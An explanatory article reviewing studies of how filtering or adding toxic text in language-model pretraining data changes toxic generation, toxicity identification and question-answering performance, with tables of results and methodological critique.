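# How the Share of Toxic Text in Pretraining Affects Toxic Generation and Toxicity Identification

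## What is varied in these experiments, and what is measured?

Large language models learn from very large collections of text, mostly from the web. Some of that text is toxic, meaning insulting, hateful, threatening, obscene or sexually explicit. Developers often filter it out before training, expecting the model to write less of it. But a model that has seen little abuse could find it harder to tell abuse from ordinary argument, which it may later have to do when moderating a discussion platform. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested both effects by training models of the same design on more and less strictly filtered text. Stricter filters reduced both toxic writing and the ability to recognise it.

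The filter is applied to the data used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. During pretraining, a model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) in a text from the ones before it, and its internal weights are adjusted slightly after each error. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives in a plausible way. A base model has not yet gone through post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Base models suit these experiments because if two of them differ only in their pretraining text, any difference in their behavior must come from that text or from chance.

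### Scores and thresholds

A document filter uses a classifier to score every document and removes those that score above a threshold T from the corpus. Suppose a recipe page scores 0.02, a heated football thread 0.40 and a page of insults 0.93. A filter with T = 0.9 removes only the page of insults. With T = 0.3, it also removes the football thread, so a lower T means a stricter filter. An inverse filter removes the documents with the lowest scores, in this case the recipe page.

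Most of the experiments measure toxicity with the Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built to score online comments automatically. Under Jigsaw's definition, a comment is toxic if it is so rude, insulting or unfair that others would probably quit the conversation. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the scorer that is a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its scores run from 0 to 1 and are calibrated to serve as probabilities, so about seven in ten of all texts that score 0.7 should be toxic.

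The score therefore reflects how certain the scorer is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, as Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. A mild insult with an unmistakable swear word may score higher than a veiled threat. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgement and found 88% agreement on 100 web documents and 80% on 100 texts written by a model. That is good enough to sort millions of documents, although the scorer has known biases, such as scoring harmless mentions of minorities too high.

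Longpre and colleagues used thresholds of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, in line with Jigsaw's advice to choose a value between 0.3 and 0.9 according to purpose. Welbl and colleagues used much lower thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and acknowledge that such filters also discard text the classifier is unsure about. A cruder method removes any document that contains a word on a given list. The original version of C4, a widely used corpus of cleaned web pages, was filtered this way.

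Here, "toxic" usually means that a classifier flagged the text. Longpre and colleagues say this explicitly and make no claim about how a human reader would judge each document.

### Three ways to count the toxic share

These experiments vary the share of toxic text in the pretraining data. That share can be the fraction of documents that score above a toxicity threshold, commonly 0.5, or the fraction of tokens that come from a source known for abuse, whether or not the individual texts are toxic. Some arguments depend instead on the number of toxic documents a model is trained on. A dataset can be high on one of these measures and low on another.

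Toxic documents can make up a larger share of a corpus's text than of its documents when they are longer than average. Longpre and colleagues report that highly toxic documents are 2.5 times as long as the average document in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources. If a tenth of all documents are toxic and each is 2.5 times the average length, they make up a quarter of the text.

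A large corpus can contain more toxic documents than a small one even if a smaller share of its documents are toxic. Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the training documents of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 score 0.5 or more for toxicity. Welbl and colleagues report 0.6% for the original C4. But C4 contains about 365 million documents and GPT-2's corpus about 8 million, so C4 has roughly 2.2 million toxic documents and GPT-2's corpus has roughly 340,000.

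Counting toxic text by source can mislabel individual documents. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed C4 with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation, and treated C4 as clean and 4chan as toxic. Under this rule, a polite question about a video game counts as toxic if it was posted on 4chan, and an insult in C4 counts as clean. Their "0%" mixture has no 4chan posts, but it probably still contains some toxic documents. The 25% label on their highest dose is also approximate. The 5.6 billion tokens of 4chan are 21.8% of the 25.7 billion total, or 27.9% of the 20.1 billion tokens of C4.

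### Removing toxic text and adding it

Longpre et al. and Welbl et al. ran removal experiments. They started from a natural corpus, removed documents above a toxicity threshold, and trained one model on each filtered corpus. Model design and training length stayed the same throughout. In the Longpre experiment, every large model (1.5 billion parameters) trained for 88,064 steps of 4,096 text sequences each.

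Filtering also reduces the amount of distinct text. At T = 0.3, C4 loses 39.2% of its data, including 15 percentage points that score between 0.3 and 0.5 and so are, by the classifier's estimate, more likely harmless than toxic. Because the number of training steps is fixed, the remaining text is repeated more often. An inverse filter also removes text. Longpre and colleagues removed the 7.8% of C4 that scored below 0.06, which raised the share scoring above 0.5 from 24.2% to 26.2%, even though no toxic documents were added.

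An addition experiment holds the clean text constant and adds measured amounts of toxic text. Li and colleagues did this with models of about one billion parameters, raising the toxic share from 0% to 25% in nominal steps of five percentage points and training each mixture twice from different random starting points. If a model trained on more toxic text does worse at some task, a loss of clean text cannot be the reason. However, the total amount of text also grows, so the model with the most toxic text trains on 28% more tokens than the model with none.

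A developer who wants to know how a particular filter would change a corpus needs a removal experiment, because the filter will also remove long and borderline documents in practice. An addition experiment gives a cleaner comparison for the narrower question of what toxic text contributes.

### Why a threshold is not a fixed dose

A threshold sets the highest score a document may have, and the amount of text it removes depends on the corpus. The table shows how much of each corpus remains after filtering. The 99.4% figure is derived from Welbl and colleagues' report that 0.6% of documents scored above the cut-off; they did not train a model at that threshold.

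| Threshold T | C4 without the word list (Longpre and colleagues) | The Pile (Longpre and colleagues) | C4 with the word list (Welbl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 97.7% | 99.1% | |
| 0.9 | 94.9% | 97.4% | |
| 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.8% | |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 80.7% | 99.4% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 60.1% | |
| 0.2 | | | 85% |
| 0.1 | | | 57% |
| 0.05 | | | 22% |

The filter at 0.2 in the last column removes less than half as much as the filter at 0.3 in the others, even though its lower threshold looks stricter. Even within one study, the order of the corpora can change with the threshold. C4 loses more than the Pile at every threshold down to 0.5, but slightly less at 0.3. The share of documents above 0.5 does not solve the problem of comparing filters, because it is zero after a filter at either 0.5 or 0.3, even though the two remainders differ by 15% of the original corpus.

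The largest discrepancy is in the share of each corpus above the 0.5 cut-off. Longpre and colleagues report 24.2% for C4 and 19.3% for the Pile, but the reported shares are only 4.3% for GPT-2's training documents and 0.6% for the original C4. Real differences between corpora must account for part of this. GPT-2's corpus consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, whereas the Pile includes a large collection of books, which Longpre and colleagues found to be its most toxic component. But differences between corpora cannot explain the gap between 24.2% and 0.6%, because both figures are for versions of C4.

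Welbl and colleagues attribute their low figure of 0.6% to the word list, and Longpre and colleagues used a copy of C4 without it. The list clearly matters, but it does not account for the whole difference. In the Longpre copy, 24.2% of the data scored above 0.5, and applying the word list removes 21.4% of the data. Even if every removed document scored above 0.5, the remaining 2.8 points would make up 3.6% of what is left, six times the figure that Welbl and colleagues measured. The real share is probably higher, because a word list also catches harmless uses of the listed words. GPT-2's corpus also suggests that word lists do not fully explain differences in toxic share. OpenAI had applied blocklists to it, but Gehman and colleagues still found twice the toxic share that they found in OpenWebText, an open imitation of the same corpus, where the share was 2.1%.

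The unit of counting may explain some of the rest. Longpre and colleagues report what remains as a percentage of the data, which could mean documents or the amount of text. If it means text, and flagged documents are 2.5 times the average length, then 24.2% of the text in C4 corresponds to about 9.7% of its documents. For the Pile, with a ratio of 3.5, the equivalent is 5.5%, which is not far from the GPT-2 figure.

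Scores also depend on how a scorer built for short comments is applied to a long document. It can be run on the whole text, on only the opening, or on each passage separately, with the highest score kept. A novel with a single obscene scene passes the filter if its passage scores are averaged but fails if the highest score is used. Jigsaw also introduced a new generation of the scorer in 2022, after the work on GPT-2's corpus and the original C4, so identical documents may have received different scores. How much each of these factors affects the scores is unknown. The proportion of data removed is therefore a better basis for comparing studies than the threshold, but its unit needs to be stated.

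### Measuring toxic generation

To measure toxic generation, researchers give a model the beginning of a text, let it continue, and score the continuation for toxicity, usually with the same Perspective API that filtered the training data. The standard set of prompts is RealToxicityPrompts. Gehman and colleagues built it from 100,000 sentences in OpenWebText, with 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity score range, and used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts score 0.5 or more on their own and count as toxic. If a model were given the invented, harmless prompt "When the referee blew his whistle, the home fans", the continuation "sang until the lights went out" would score close to zero, and "called him a useless clown" would score much higher.

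The usual measure on this benchmark is the proportion of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. This proportion can be high even when few continuations are toxic. For GPT-2 it was 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. If all continuations were independent and equally likely to score 0.5 or more, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would give 48% over 25 attempts.

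Longpre and colleagues also used the representational-bias prompts, which researchers at Google developed for the language model PaLM. These prompts insert terms for gender, race and religion into sentence templates. An invented example is "The Buddhist neighbour was known for", which a model might harmlessly continue with "her excellent plum jam". The model writes 50 continuations per prompt, and the measure is the average proportion with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more. Because this measure averages over attempts, its values are much lower than those for RealToxicityPrompts. The model that Longpre and colleagues trained on unfiltered C4 scored 3.9% on the identity prompts and 41.8% on the non-toxic half of RealToxicityPrompts, but these two figures are not directly comparable.

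Both of these are toxicity rates, which depend on a cut-off. Other studies report the mean toxicity score, and the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model writes ten continuations, nine with a score of 0.05 and one with 0.9. Its rate is 10% and its mean score is 0.135. A second model writes ten continuations that all score 0.4, so its rate is zero and its mean is 0.4. If the calibration holds, human readers would object to about four of the second model's texts, so a rate of zero can be misleading. Gehman and colleagues also report the expected maximum toxicity, which is the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts.

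Longpre and colleagues summarize their generation measures as the average percentage change from the model trained on unfiltered data. A fall from 4% to 3% on the identity prompts therefore counts as much as a fall from 80% to 60% on the toxic prompts.

### Measuring toxicity identification

For toxicity identification, the model classifies a finished text. The datasets contain different kinds of toxicity, and the examples here are again invented.

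- ToxiGen contains subtle and implicit toxicity towards minority groups, often without a single rude word. "Left-handed people are charming, as long as nobody lets them near the scissors" is a harmless imitation.
- Social Bias Frames concerns the offensive stereotypes that a text implies. "What do you call a Ruritanian who arrives on time? A tourist" implies that the people of this fictional country are always late.
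- DynaHate covers hate speech such as derogation and dehumanisation, in rounds of examples designed to mislead existing classifiers. "Ruritanians are just pigeons in overcoats" would be a mild case.

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from one dataset at a time, then tested it on unseen examples from the same dataset. All models received the same labelled examples, so systematic differences in the results should stem from pretraining. They measured performance by AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Random guessing gives 50%. The model pretrained on unfiltered C4 scored from 84.2% on the fourth round of DynaHate to 91.2% on Social Bias Frames.

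Few-shot accuracy is measured without fine-tuning. The model sees a few labelled examples in its prompt and then labels a new text, and accuracy is the proportion of correct labels. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the cut-off between toxic and harmless. If a model gives two toxic texts scores of 0.4 and 0.3 and two harmless texts 0.2 and 0.1, its AUC is 100%, but with a cut-off of 0.5 it labels all four texts harmless and its accuracy is only 50%. Fine-tuning can also teach a model much of what its pretraining lacked, so models with a small difference in AUC after fine-tuning may have differed more in ability before it.

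## What happens when the toxicity filter is made stricter?

Longpre and colleagues trained 28 large models and used 15 of them to test the effect of filtering out toxic text. Seven of the 15 were trained on versions of the Pile and eight on versions of C4. On both corpora, every stricter threshold lowered the overall toxicity identification score, and nearly every one reduced toxic generation. The strictest filter on C4 roughly halved toxic generation but lowered the identification score by only about 5%.

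### How the experiment worked

All fifteen models are decoder-only transformers, like the GPT models, with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Longpre and colleagues removed near-duplicate documents from both corpora before applying any toxicity filter. Each model trained for 88,064 steps on sequences of 512 tokens, about 185 billion tokens in total, regardless of how much text the filter left.

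For each corpus, one model was trained on the full data, five on versions filtered at thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.3, and one on a version filtered with the word list from the original C4. Another model was trained on an inversely filtered version of C4, but there was no such version of the Pile.

The generation tests used the base models without further training. They drew each token at random from the model's 40 most likely candidates, weighted by probability, so repeated continuations of the same prompt differ.

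For the identification tests, Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each dataset for 10,000 steps with 128 labelled texts per step, or 1.28 million texts counting repeats. Any differences that remained between the models therefore persisted through ordinary fine-tuning. These differences might be larger or smaller if the models had to classify text from a prompt alone. Longpre and colleagues expect results in the two settings to correlate strongly, but they did not test this.

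### The results

The first table gives the identification results for all fifteen models. "Removed" is the percentage of the corpus that the filter took out. The next four columns are AUC values in percent. SBF stands for Social Bias Frames, and DH3 and DH4 stand for the third and fourth rounds of DynaHate.

| Corpus and filter | Removed | SBF | ToxiGen | DH3 | DH4 | Identification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
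| C4, inverse (0.06) | 7.8 | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4 |
| C4, full | 0 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| C4, T = 0.95 | 2.3 | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7 |
| C4, T = 0.9 | 5.1 | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9 |
| C4, T = 0.7 | 14.2 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6 |
| C4, T = 0.5 | 24.2 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8 |
| C4, T = 0.3 | 39.2 | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2 |
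| C4, word list | 21.4 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | −1.8 |
| Pile, full | 0 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 0.0 |
| Pile, T = 0.95 | 0.9 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | −0.5 |
| Pile, T = 0.9 | 2.6 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 86.4 | 83.7 | −0.9 |
| Pile, T = 0.7 | 9.2 | 89.9 | 90.9 | 87.4 | 82.7 | −1.0 |
| Pile, T = 0.5 | 19.3 | 89.4 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 82.8 | −1.6 |
| Pile, T = 0.3 | 39.9 | 88.4 | 89.9 | 85.3 | 81.3 | −2.7 |
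| Pile, word list | 29.3 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.3 | 82.4 | −1.6 |

The second table shows how often the same models generate toxic text. For the toxic and non-toxic prompts, which come from RealToxicityPrompts, it gives the percentage of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. For the identity prompts, it gives the average percentage of continuations that are toxic, with a 95% confidence interval.

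| Corpus and filter | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Generation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, inverse (0.06) | 87.8 | 49.6 | 4.8 ± 0.8 | +15.6 |
| C4, full | 84.6 | 41.8 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 0.0 |
| C4, T = 0.95 | 84.3 | 41.9 | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 0.0 |
| C4, T = 0.9 | 81.1 | 40.3 | 3.1 ± 0.6 | −9.0 |
| C4, T = 0.7 | 71.3 | 34.8 | 2.4 ± 0.5 | −23.8 |
| C4, T = 0.5 | 65.2 | 30.0 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | −35.0 |
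| C4, T = 0.3 | 55.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | −52.1 |
| C4, word list | 74.7 | 31.8 | 2.3 ± 0.5 | −25.6 |
| Pile, full | 88.9 | 44.4 | 4.6 ± 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Pile, T = 0.95 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 4.6 ± 0.8 | −1.9 |
| Pile, T = 0.9 | 80.4 | 41.9 | 4.0 ± 0.6 | −9.2 |
| Pile, T = 0.7 | 83.3 | 39.9 | 2.9 ± 0.5 | −18.1 |
| Pile, T = 0.5 | 83.3 | 35.0 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | −26.7 |
| Pile, T = 0.3 | 78.5 | 31.4 | 2.2 ± 0.5 | −31.1 |
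| Pile, word list | 76.1 | 33.6 | 2.5 ± 0.6 | −28.0 |

Each of the two scores is an average of percentage changes from the model trained on the full corpus. For C4 at T = 0.3, the AUC on the fourth round of DynaHate falls from 84.2 to 75.6, a loss of 10.2% of the starting value. The other losses are 7.8% on the third round, 2.0% on Social Bias Frames and 1.0% on ToxiGen, where the AUC falls from 91.1 to 90.2. The mean of these four losses is 5.2%. None of the four is close to that average, in which DynaHate has half the weight because two of its rounds count separately.

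The generation score works the same way. At T = 0.3 on C4, it falls by 35% on toxic prompts, 53% on non-toxic prompts and 69% on identity prompts, an average of about 52%.

The two scores are on different scales, so a direct comparison doesn't show that the filter's benefit is ten times its harm. Toxic generation can fall by 100%, whereas a classifier that guesses at random still has an AUC of 50%. If the C4 model lost all ability to identify toxicity, its identification score would be about −44%.

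The loss can also be measured in ranking mistakes. An AUC of 84.2% means that the classifier ranks a toxic text below a harmless one in 15.8% of random pairs. Averaged over the four tests, the model trained on full C4 makes this mistake in 11.1% of pairs. The rate rises to 12.7% at T = 0.5, a 14% increase, and to 15.7% at T = 0.3, a 41% increase. The strictest filter therefore makes toxicity identification considerably worse, though the proportional change is still smaller than the fall in toxic generation.

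### Toxic generation falls fairly steadily

On C4, the generation score falls fairly steadily as the filter removes more text. Between T = 0.9 and T = 0.3, each additional percentage point of the corpus removed lowers the score by 1.1 to 1.6 points. The pattern breaks mainly at the loosest thresholds, where removing the 2.3% of C4 that scores above 0.95 did not change the generation score, but removing the next 2.8% lowered it by nine points. With only one model per threshold, it is hard to tell whether the highest-scoring documents matter so little or whether the T = 0.95 model happened to come out slightly more toxic than usual.

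Toxic generation keeps falling when the filter is made stricter than the usual cut-off of 0.5. Lowering the C4 threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces the generation score by another 17 points, even though it removes only documents scored as more likely harmless than toxic. If the scores are well calibrated, 30% to 50% of these documents are toxic, which would help explain the drop. It would also mean that data "without toxic text" at T = 0.5 still contains a lot of it.

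For the identity prompts, the confidence intervals of the models filtered at T = 0.7 and below don't overlap with that of the unfiltered model on either corpus. At T = 0.9 they do overlap, so the apparent improvement there could be due to random sampling. These intervals apply only to the models that Longpre and colleagues trained, and don't measure how much the results would change if someone trained the same model again.

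The three generation tests give different estimates of how much a strict filter helps, partly because they count toxic output differently. The RealToxicityPrompts measure counts a prompt as failed if at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, so it barely changes when toxic continuations are common. A model that writes them half the time and one that writes them a quarter of the time both fail on almost every prompt. If all continuations were independent and equally likely to be toxic, the fall from 84.6% to 55.0% on toxic prompts would correspond to a fall from 7.2% to 3.1% of individual continuations, a reduction of 56%. The equivalent reduction for non-toxic prompts is 59%. These figures are rough because real prompts vary in how easily they provoke toxic text, but they bring the results of these two tests much closer to the 69% reduction on identity prompts.

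Filtering has a weaker effect on the Pile than on C4. At T = 0.3, both corpora lose nearly 40% of their data, but the generation score falls by 31.1% on the Pile and 52.1% on C4. The gap is widest on toxic prompts, where the filtered Pile model writes something toxic for 78.5% of prompts, compared with 55.0% for the filtered C4 model. The Pile results on these prompts are also erratic. The rate falls to 80.4% at T = 0.9, then rises to 83.3% at the stricter thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5.

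Longpre and colleagues do not explain why the corpora differ. Document length may be one reason, because documents in the Pile are on average 2.4 times as long as those in C4, and a long document can contain toxic passages even if its overall score is low. The prompts may also resemble the Pile more closely, since they come from OpenWebText and the Pile includes a later collection of the same kind. A model trained on similar pages may be more likely to continue the prompts in their original tone. Neither explanation has been tested.

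### Identification changes little until the strictest filter on C4

Down to T = 0.5, no identification test on either corpus loses more than 2.9 points of AUC. The overall scores at that threshold are −1.8% for C4 and −1.6% for the Pile, even though the filters have removed about a quarter and a fifth of the data, respectively. Scores on individual tests do not fall smoothly. On the third round of DynaHate, the C4 score drops to 86.1 at T = 0.7 and recovers to 86.9 at T = 0.5, while the Pile score drops to 86.4 at T = 0.9 and recovers to 87.4 at T = 0.7. Identification results often change by about one point in either direction, so small differences between neighboring thresholds mean little.

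Filtering has little effect on ToxiGen results. AUC never falls more than 0.9 points below the unfiltered value on either corpus. A toxicity scorer may often miss the subtle prejudice in this dataset, so the filters might leave most text of this kind in the corpus. Fine-tuning could also be enough to teach the task, whatever the model saw in pretraining.

At T = 0.3 on C4, the identification score drops from −1.8% to −5.2%. Almost all of this drop comes from DynaHate. Compared with T = 0.5, its third round loses 4.8 points and its fourth loses 6.3, while Social Bias Frames and ToxiGen lose 0.4 and 0.3. One interpretation is that the strictest filter leaves too little borderline text for a model to learn to recognize hate speech that people wrote specifically to fool classifiers.

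The Pile gives little support to the idea that identification collapses below some threshold. Moving from T = 0.5 to T = 0.3 removes another 20.6% of the Pile, compared with 15% of C4, but the two DynaHate rounds lose only 0.7 and 1.5 points. The sudden drop therefore appears only on C4, and only in DynaHate. The two DynaHate rounds also don't confirm each other independently. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned once per dataset, so both results probably come from the same fine-tuned model, and one bad run would have lowered both scores. The evidence is firmer for a gradual loss of one to three percent, which appears on both corpora, than for a collapse.

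A developer also couldn't assume that problems will start at T = 0.3 in another corpus, because Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of their copy of C4 even at the stricter threshold of T = 0.2.

### A word list instead of a classifier

Filtering with the word list, "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", produced much the same pattern as the threshold filters. On C4, it lowered the generation score by 25.6% and the identification score by 1.8%. On the Pile, it lowered them by 28.0% and 1.6%.

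A fair comparison of the two kinds of filter requires that they remove the same amount of text. The word list removed 21.4% of C4, which lies between the amounts the classifier removed at T = 0.7 and T = 0.5. Linear interpolation between those two results suggests that a classifier filter of equal size would have lowered the generation score by about 32%, so the list was somewhat less efficient on C4. On the Pile, the same calculation gives about 29%, practically the same as the list achieved. On toxic prompts, the word-list model had the lowest rate of all the Pile models, at 76.1%.

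The word list removed more of the Pile than of C4, whereas the classifier at T = 0.5 removed less of the Pile than of C4. The list probably removed more of the Pile because the Pile's documents are longer. It rejects a whole document, even a novel, for a single listed word, and longer documents are more likely to contain one.

### Removing the least toxic text

The model trained on inversely filtered C4 had the highest AUC of all fifteen models on each of the four identification tests, with an overall gain of 1.4%. It also generated more toxic text, with a 15.6% rise in its generation score. Most of that increase came from non-toxic prompts, where the rate rose from 41.8% to 49.6%, and from identity prompts, where it rose from 3.9% to 4.8%. The confidence intervals for the two identity figures overlap.

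Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters for models that need to identify toxicity well. They also suggest that developers prioritize identification over low toxic generation during pretraining, reasoning that other methods can reduce toxic generation afterwards. They mention instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, and methods that steer the choice of words during generation. The researchers did not apply these methods to their own models, so the experiment does not show that a model trained on inversely filtered data would end up both good at identification and safe to use.

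The inverse filter raised the toxic share of C4 by only about two percentage points, so it is also unclear what its result demonstrates. Because training length was fixed, the model trained on each remaining document about 8.5% more often. For the other C4 models, the filter at T = 0.5 reduced the toxic share by 24.2 points and the generation score by 35.0%, or about 1.4% per point. The filter at T = 0.9 reduced them by about 4.1 points and 9.0%, or about 2.2% per point. At these rates, a two-point increase in the toxic share should raise toxic generation by between 3% and 4.5%, but the measured increase was at least three times as large.

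The identification gain is also larger than expected. Longpre and colleagues measured an improvement of 1.4%, while the same calculation predicts between 0.2% and 0.5%. Toxic text could have a stronger effect at higher shares, but the results for the ordinary filters don't suggest such a steep rise just above 24%.

The text the inverse filter removed may matter more than the small rise in toxic share. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents score higher than low-toxicity documents on a quality classifier that compares text with Wikipedia, books and selected websites. By removing the least toxic documents, the inverse filter may therefore have acted partly as a quality filter. In the same study, filtering out low-quality text also tended to raise both toxic generation and toxicity identification.

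Chance may also explain the inverse filter's advantage. The paper gives a second set of results for full C4, in which the AUC on Social Bias Frames is 93.1 instead of 91.2. Against that baseline, the inverse filter's gain on this test would shrink from 2.0 points to 0.1. The recommendation is based on a single inversely filtered model and a single corpus, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that ordinary filters reduce toxic generation.

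### The cost in question answering

Longpre and colleagues also tested the C4 models on question answering, using a collection of 30 datasets that have nothing to do with toxicity. The questions draw on sources such as Wikipedia, news, stories and science textbooks, and some test common sense. After fine-tuning for question answering, the models trained on strictly filtered data did worse on average than the model trained on full C4:

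| Filter on C4 | Average change in question answering | Change in identification score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse (0.06) | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| T = 0.95 | +0.2% | −0.7% |
| T = 0.9 | −0.7% | −0.9% |
| T = 0.7 | −1.2% | −1.6% |
| T = 0.5 | −2.0% | −1.8% |
| T = 0.3 | −2.7% | −5.2% |

Average performance fell steadily as the filter got stricter, but the size of the drop varied by type of question. At T = 0.3, performance fell by 4.4% on questions based on web text, 3.8% on questions based on Wikipedia, and only 0.3% on academic questions. It also fell by 3.5% on contrast sets, which are existing questions that researchers altered slightly to make them harder. Performance on some groups of questions improved under loose filters. On common-sense questions, for example, it rose by 2.9% at T = 0.9 but fell below the baseline at stricter thresholds.

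Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filtering may make models worse at answering questions about Wikipedia simply because it leaves less training data. But the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. The inverse filter removed more text than the filter at T = 0.9, yet question answering improved by 1.7% with the inverse filter and declined by 0.7% with the other. In their experiments with the Pile, removing all computer code and mathematics, 19% of the corpus, lowered performance by only 0.1%. Which documents are removed also seems to matter. Documents with high toxicity scores tend to be long and well written, and include many books, so a toxicity filter removes a good deal of useful prose along with the abuse.

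Li and colleagues took the losses in both identification and question answering as the starting point for their own experiment, reasoning that removing toxic data also makes the training data less diverse. In the table, the two losses differ by no more than 0.4 percentage points at every threshold from 0.9 to 0.5. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because random guessing already gives an AUC of 50%, so a change in AUC represents a larger part of what a model has learned. Even so, down to T = 0.5 the decline in identification could largely reflect a general decline in the model rather than a specific loss of the ability to identify toxicity. Identification falls much further than question answering only at T = 0.3, and that result depends on the unusually low DynaHate scores of one C4 model.

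## What happens when a known amount of toxic text is added?

A toxicity filter removes useful prose along with abuse, so it is hard to tell which loss makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. Li and colleagues instead kept the amount of clean text the same and added posts from 4chan. As the share of 4chan posts rose, their models wrote more toxic text and became better at recognising it, while their average score on eight general benchmarks barely changed.

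### The six mixtures

Li and colleagues trained twelve models, two on each of six mixtures of C4 and 4chan, using the design of Olmo-1B, a small and fully open language model. Each model trained on 20.1 billion tokens of C4, and the 4chan posts brought the total for the largest mixture to 25.7 billion. The runs were short and finished within 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 processors. Longpre and colleagues trained their models on seven to nine times as many tokens.

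The models may also be smaller than the "1B" in their name suggests. Li and colleagues report 24 layers and a hidden size (the width of the model's internal representation) of 1,024. A standard transformer that size has roughly 350 million parameters, so either the dimensions or the "1B" may be a mistake.

Li and colleagues call their highest 4chan share, a nominal 25%, exaggerated and advise against using it in practice. They included it to make the range wide enough to contain any optimum. The exact doses are uncertain because the token totals fit neither a quarter of the whole mixture nor a quarter of the amount of C4. This matters little at low doses. The 10% mixture contains about 2.2 billion tokens of 4chan if the percentage refers to the whole mixture and 2.0 billion if it refers to C4. At 20%, the corresponding figures are 5.0 billion and 4.0 billion.

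The models with more 4chan also trained for longer. Giving every mixture the same total of 20.1 billion tokens would avoid this, but the one with the most 4chan would then contain only about 15.7 billion tokens of C4, and a poor result could come from the missing web pages. Li and colleagues compared models after equal numbers of training tokens only on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They report no such comparison for toxic generation or toxicity identification, so longer training may have influenced both.

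### What the 4chan posts contain

For their 4chan data, Li and colleagues cite the collection described in *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020). It contains 134.5 million posts in 3.4 million threads from June 2016 to November 2019, all from the "Politically Incorrect" board (/pol/), one of the site's 70 boards at the time. About 131 million of the posts contain text. Across those posts, 5.6 billion tokens would average about 43 per post, so the largest mixture may have used most of the collection. A shortage of posts would explain why the total doesn't match either reading of "25%", but that is a guess.

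Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but when Papasavva and colleagues ran the Perspective API on every post with text, 37% scored above 0.5 for toxicity, 35% for insults and 33% for profanity. By this measure of toxicity, the 10% mixture contains only about 4% toxic text, and the 25% mixture about 8.5%. Both estimates assume that toxic posts are of average length and that 0.6% of the C4 text is toxic, the share Welbl and colleagues measured.

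The 37% figure probably understates how hostile the board is. Posters on /pol/ use their own slang, including coded terms from antisemitic conspiracy theories, and a scorer trained on comments from news sites and Wikipedia may miss some of it. The toxic share also depends on whether posts or threads are counted. The collection stores each thread as one record, and a thread has 40 posts on average, of which about 15 would score above 0.5. If Li and colleagues trained on whole threads, most of the longer documents would contain several toxic posts, and "almost completely toxic" would be a fairer description.

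The posts also differ from C4 in subject and style. C4 consists of web pages such as news articles, legal texts and encyclopedia entries. A /pol/ thread is a conversation in short replies, many of which begin with the number of the post they answer. Its main subjects include elections, race, religion and relations between countries. With more /pol/ posts, the training data therefore contains more arguments, politics and discussion of ethnic and religious groups, even when the posts aren't abusive. The discussion of these groups could affect results on ToxiGen, whose toxic examples target 13 demographic groups. To separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of subject and style, the experiment would need another set of models trained with equal amounts of text from a politer political forum.

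### Toxic generation rises with the dose

To measure toxic generation, Li and colleagues drew 3,000 prompts each from RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. Researchers usually use ToxiGen to test identification, but here the model was given its texts to continue. The Perspective API then scored the continuations. The results are on a scale from 0 to 100 and appear to be average scores, so they cannot be compared directly with the toxicity rates in the filtering experiments.

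| Prompts | C4 only | 10% 4chan | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 41.40 | 49.50 | 8.10 points (20%) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 31.15 | 46.08 | 14.93 points (48%) |

Even the model trained only on C4 has high toxicity scores. A base model tends to continue a hostile opening in the same tone, and both prompt sets contain many hostile openings. Perspective's bias against harmless mentions of minorities could inflate the ToxiGen scores in particular. If part of the ToxiGen score comes from the subject of the prompt, training can change less of it, which may partly explain why the increase on ToxiGen is smaller. Li and colleagues did not test this.

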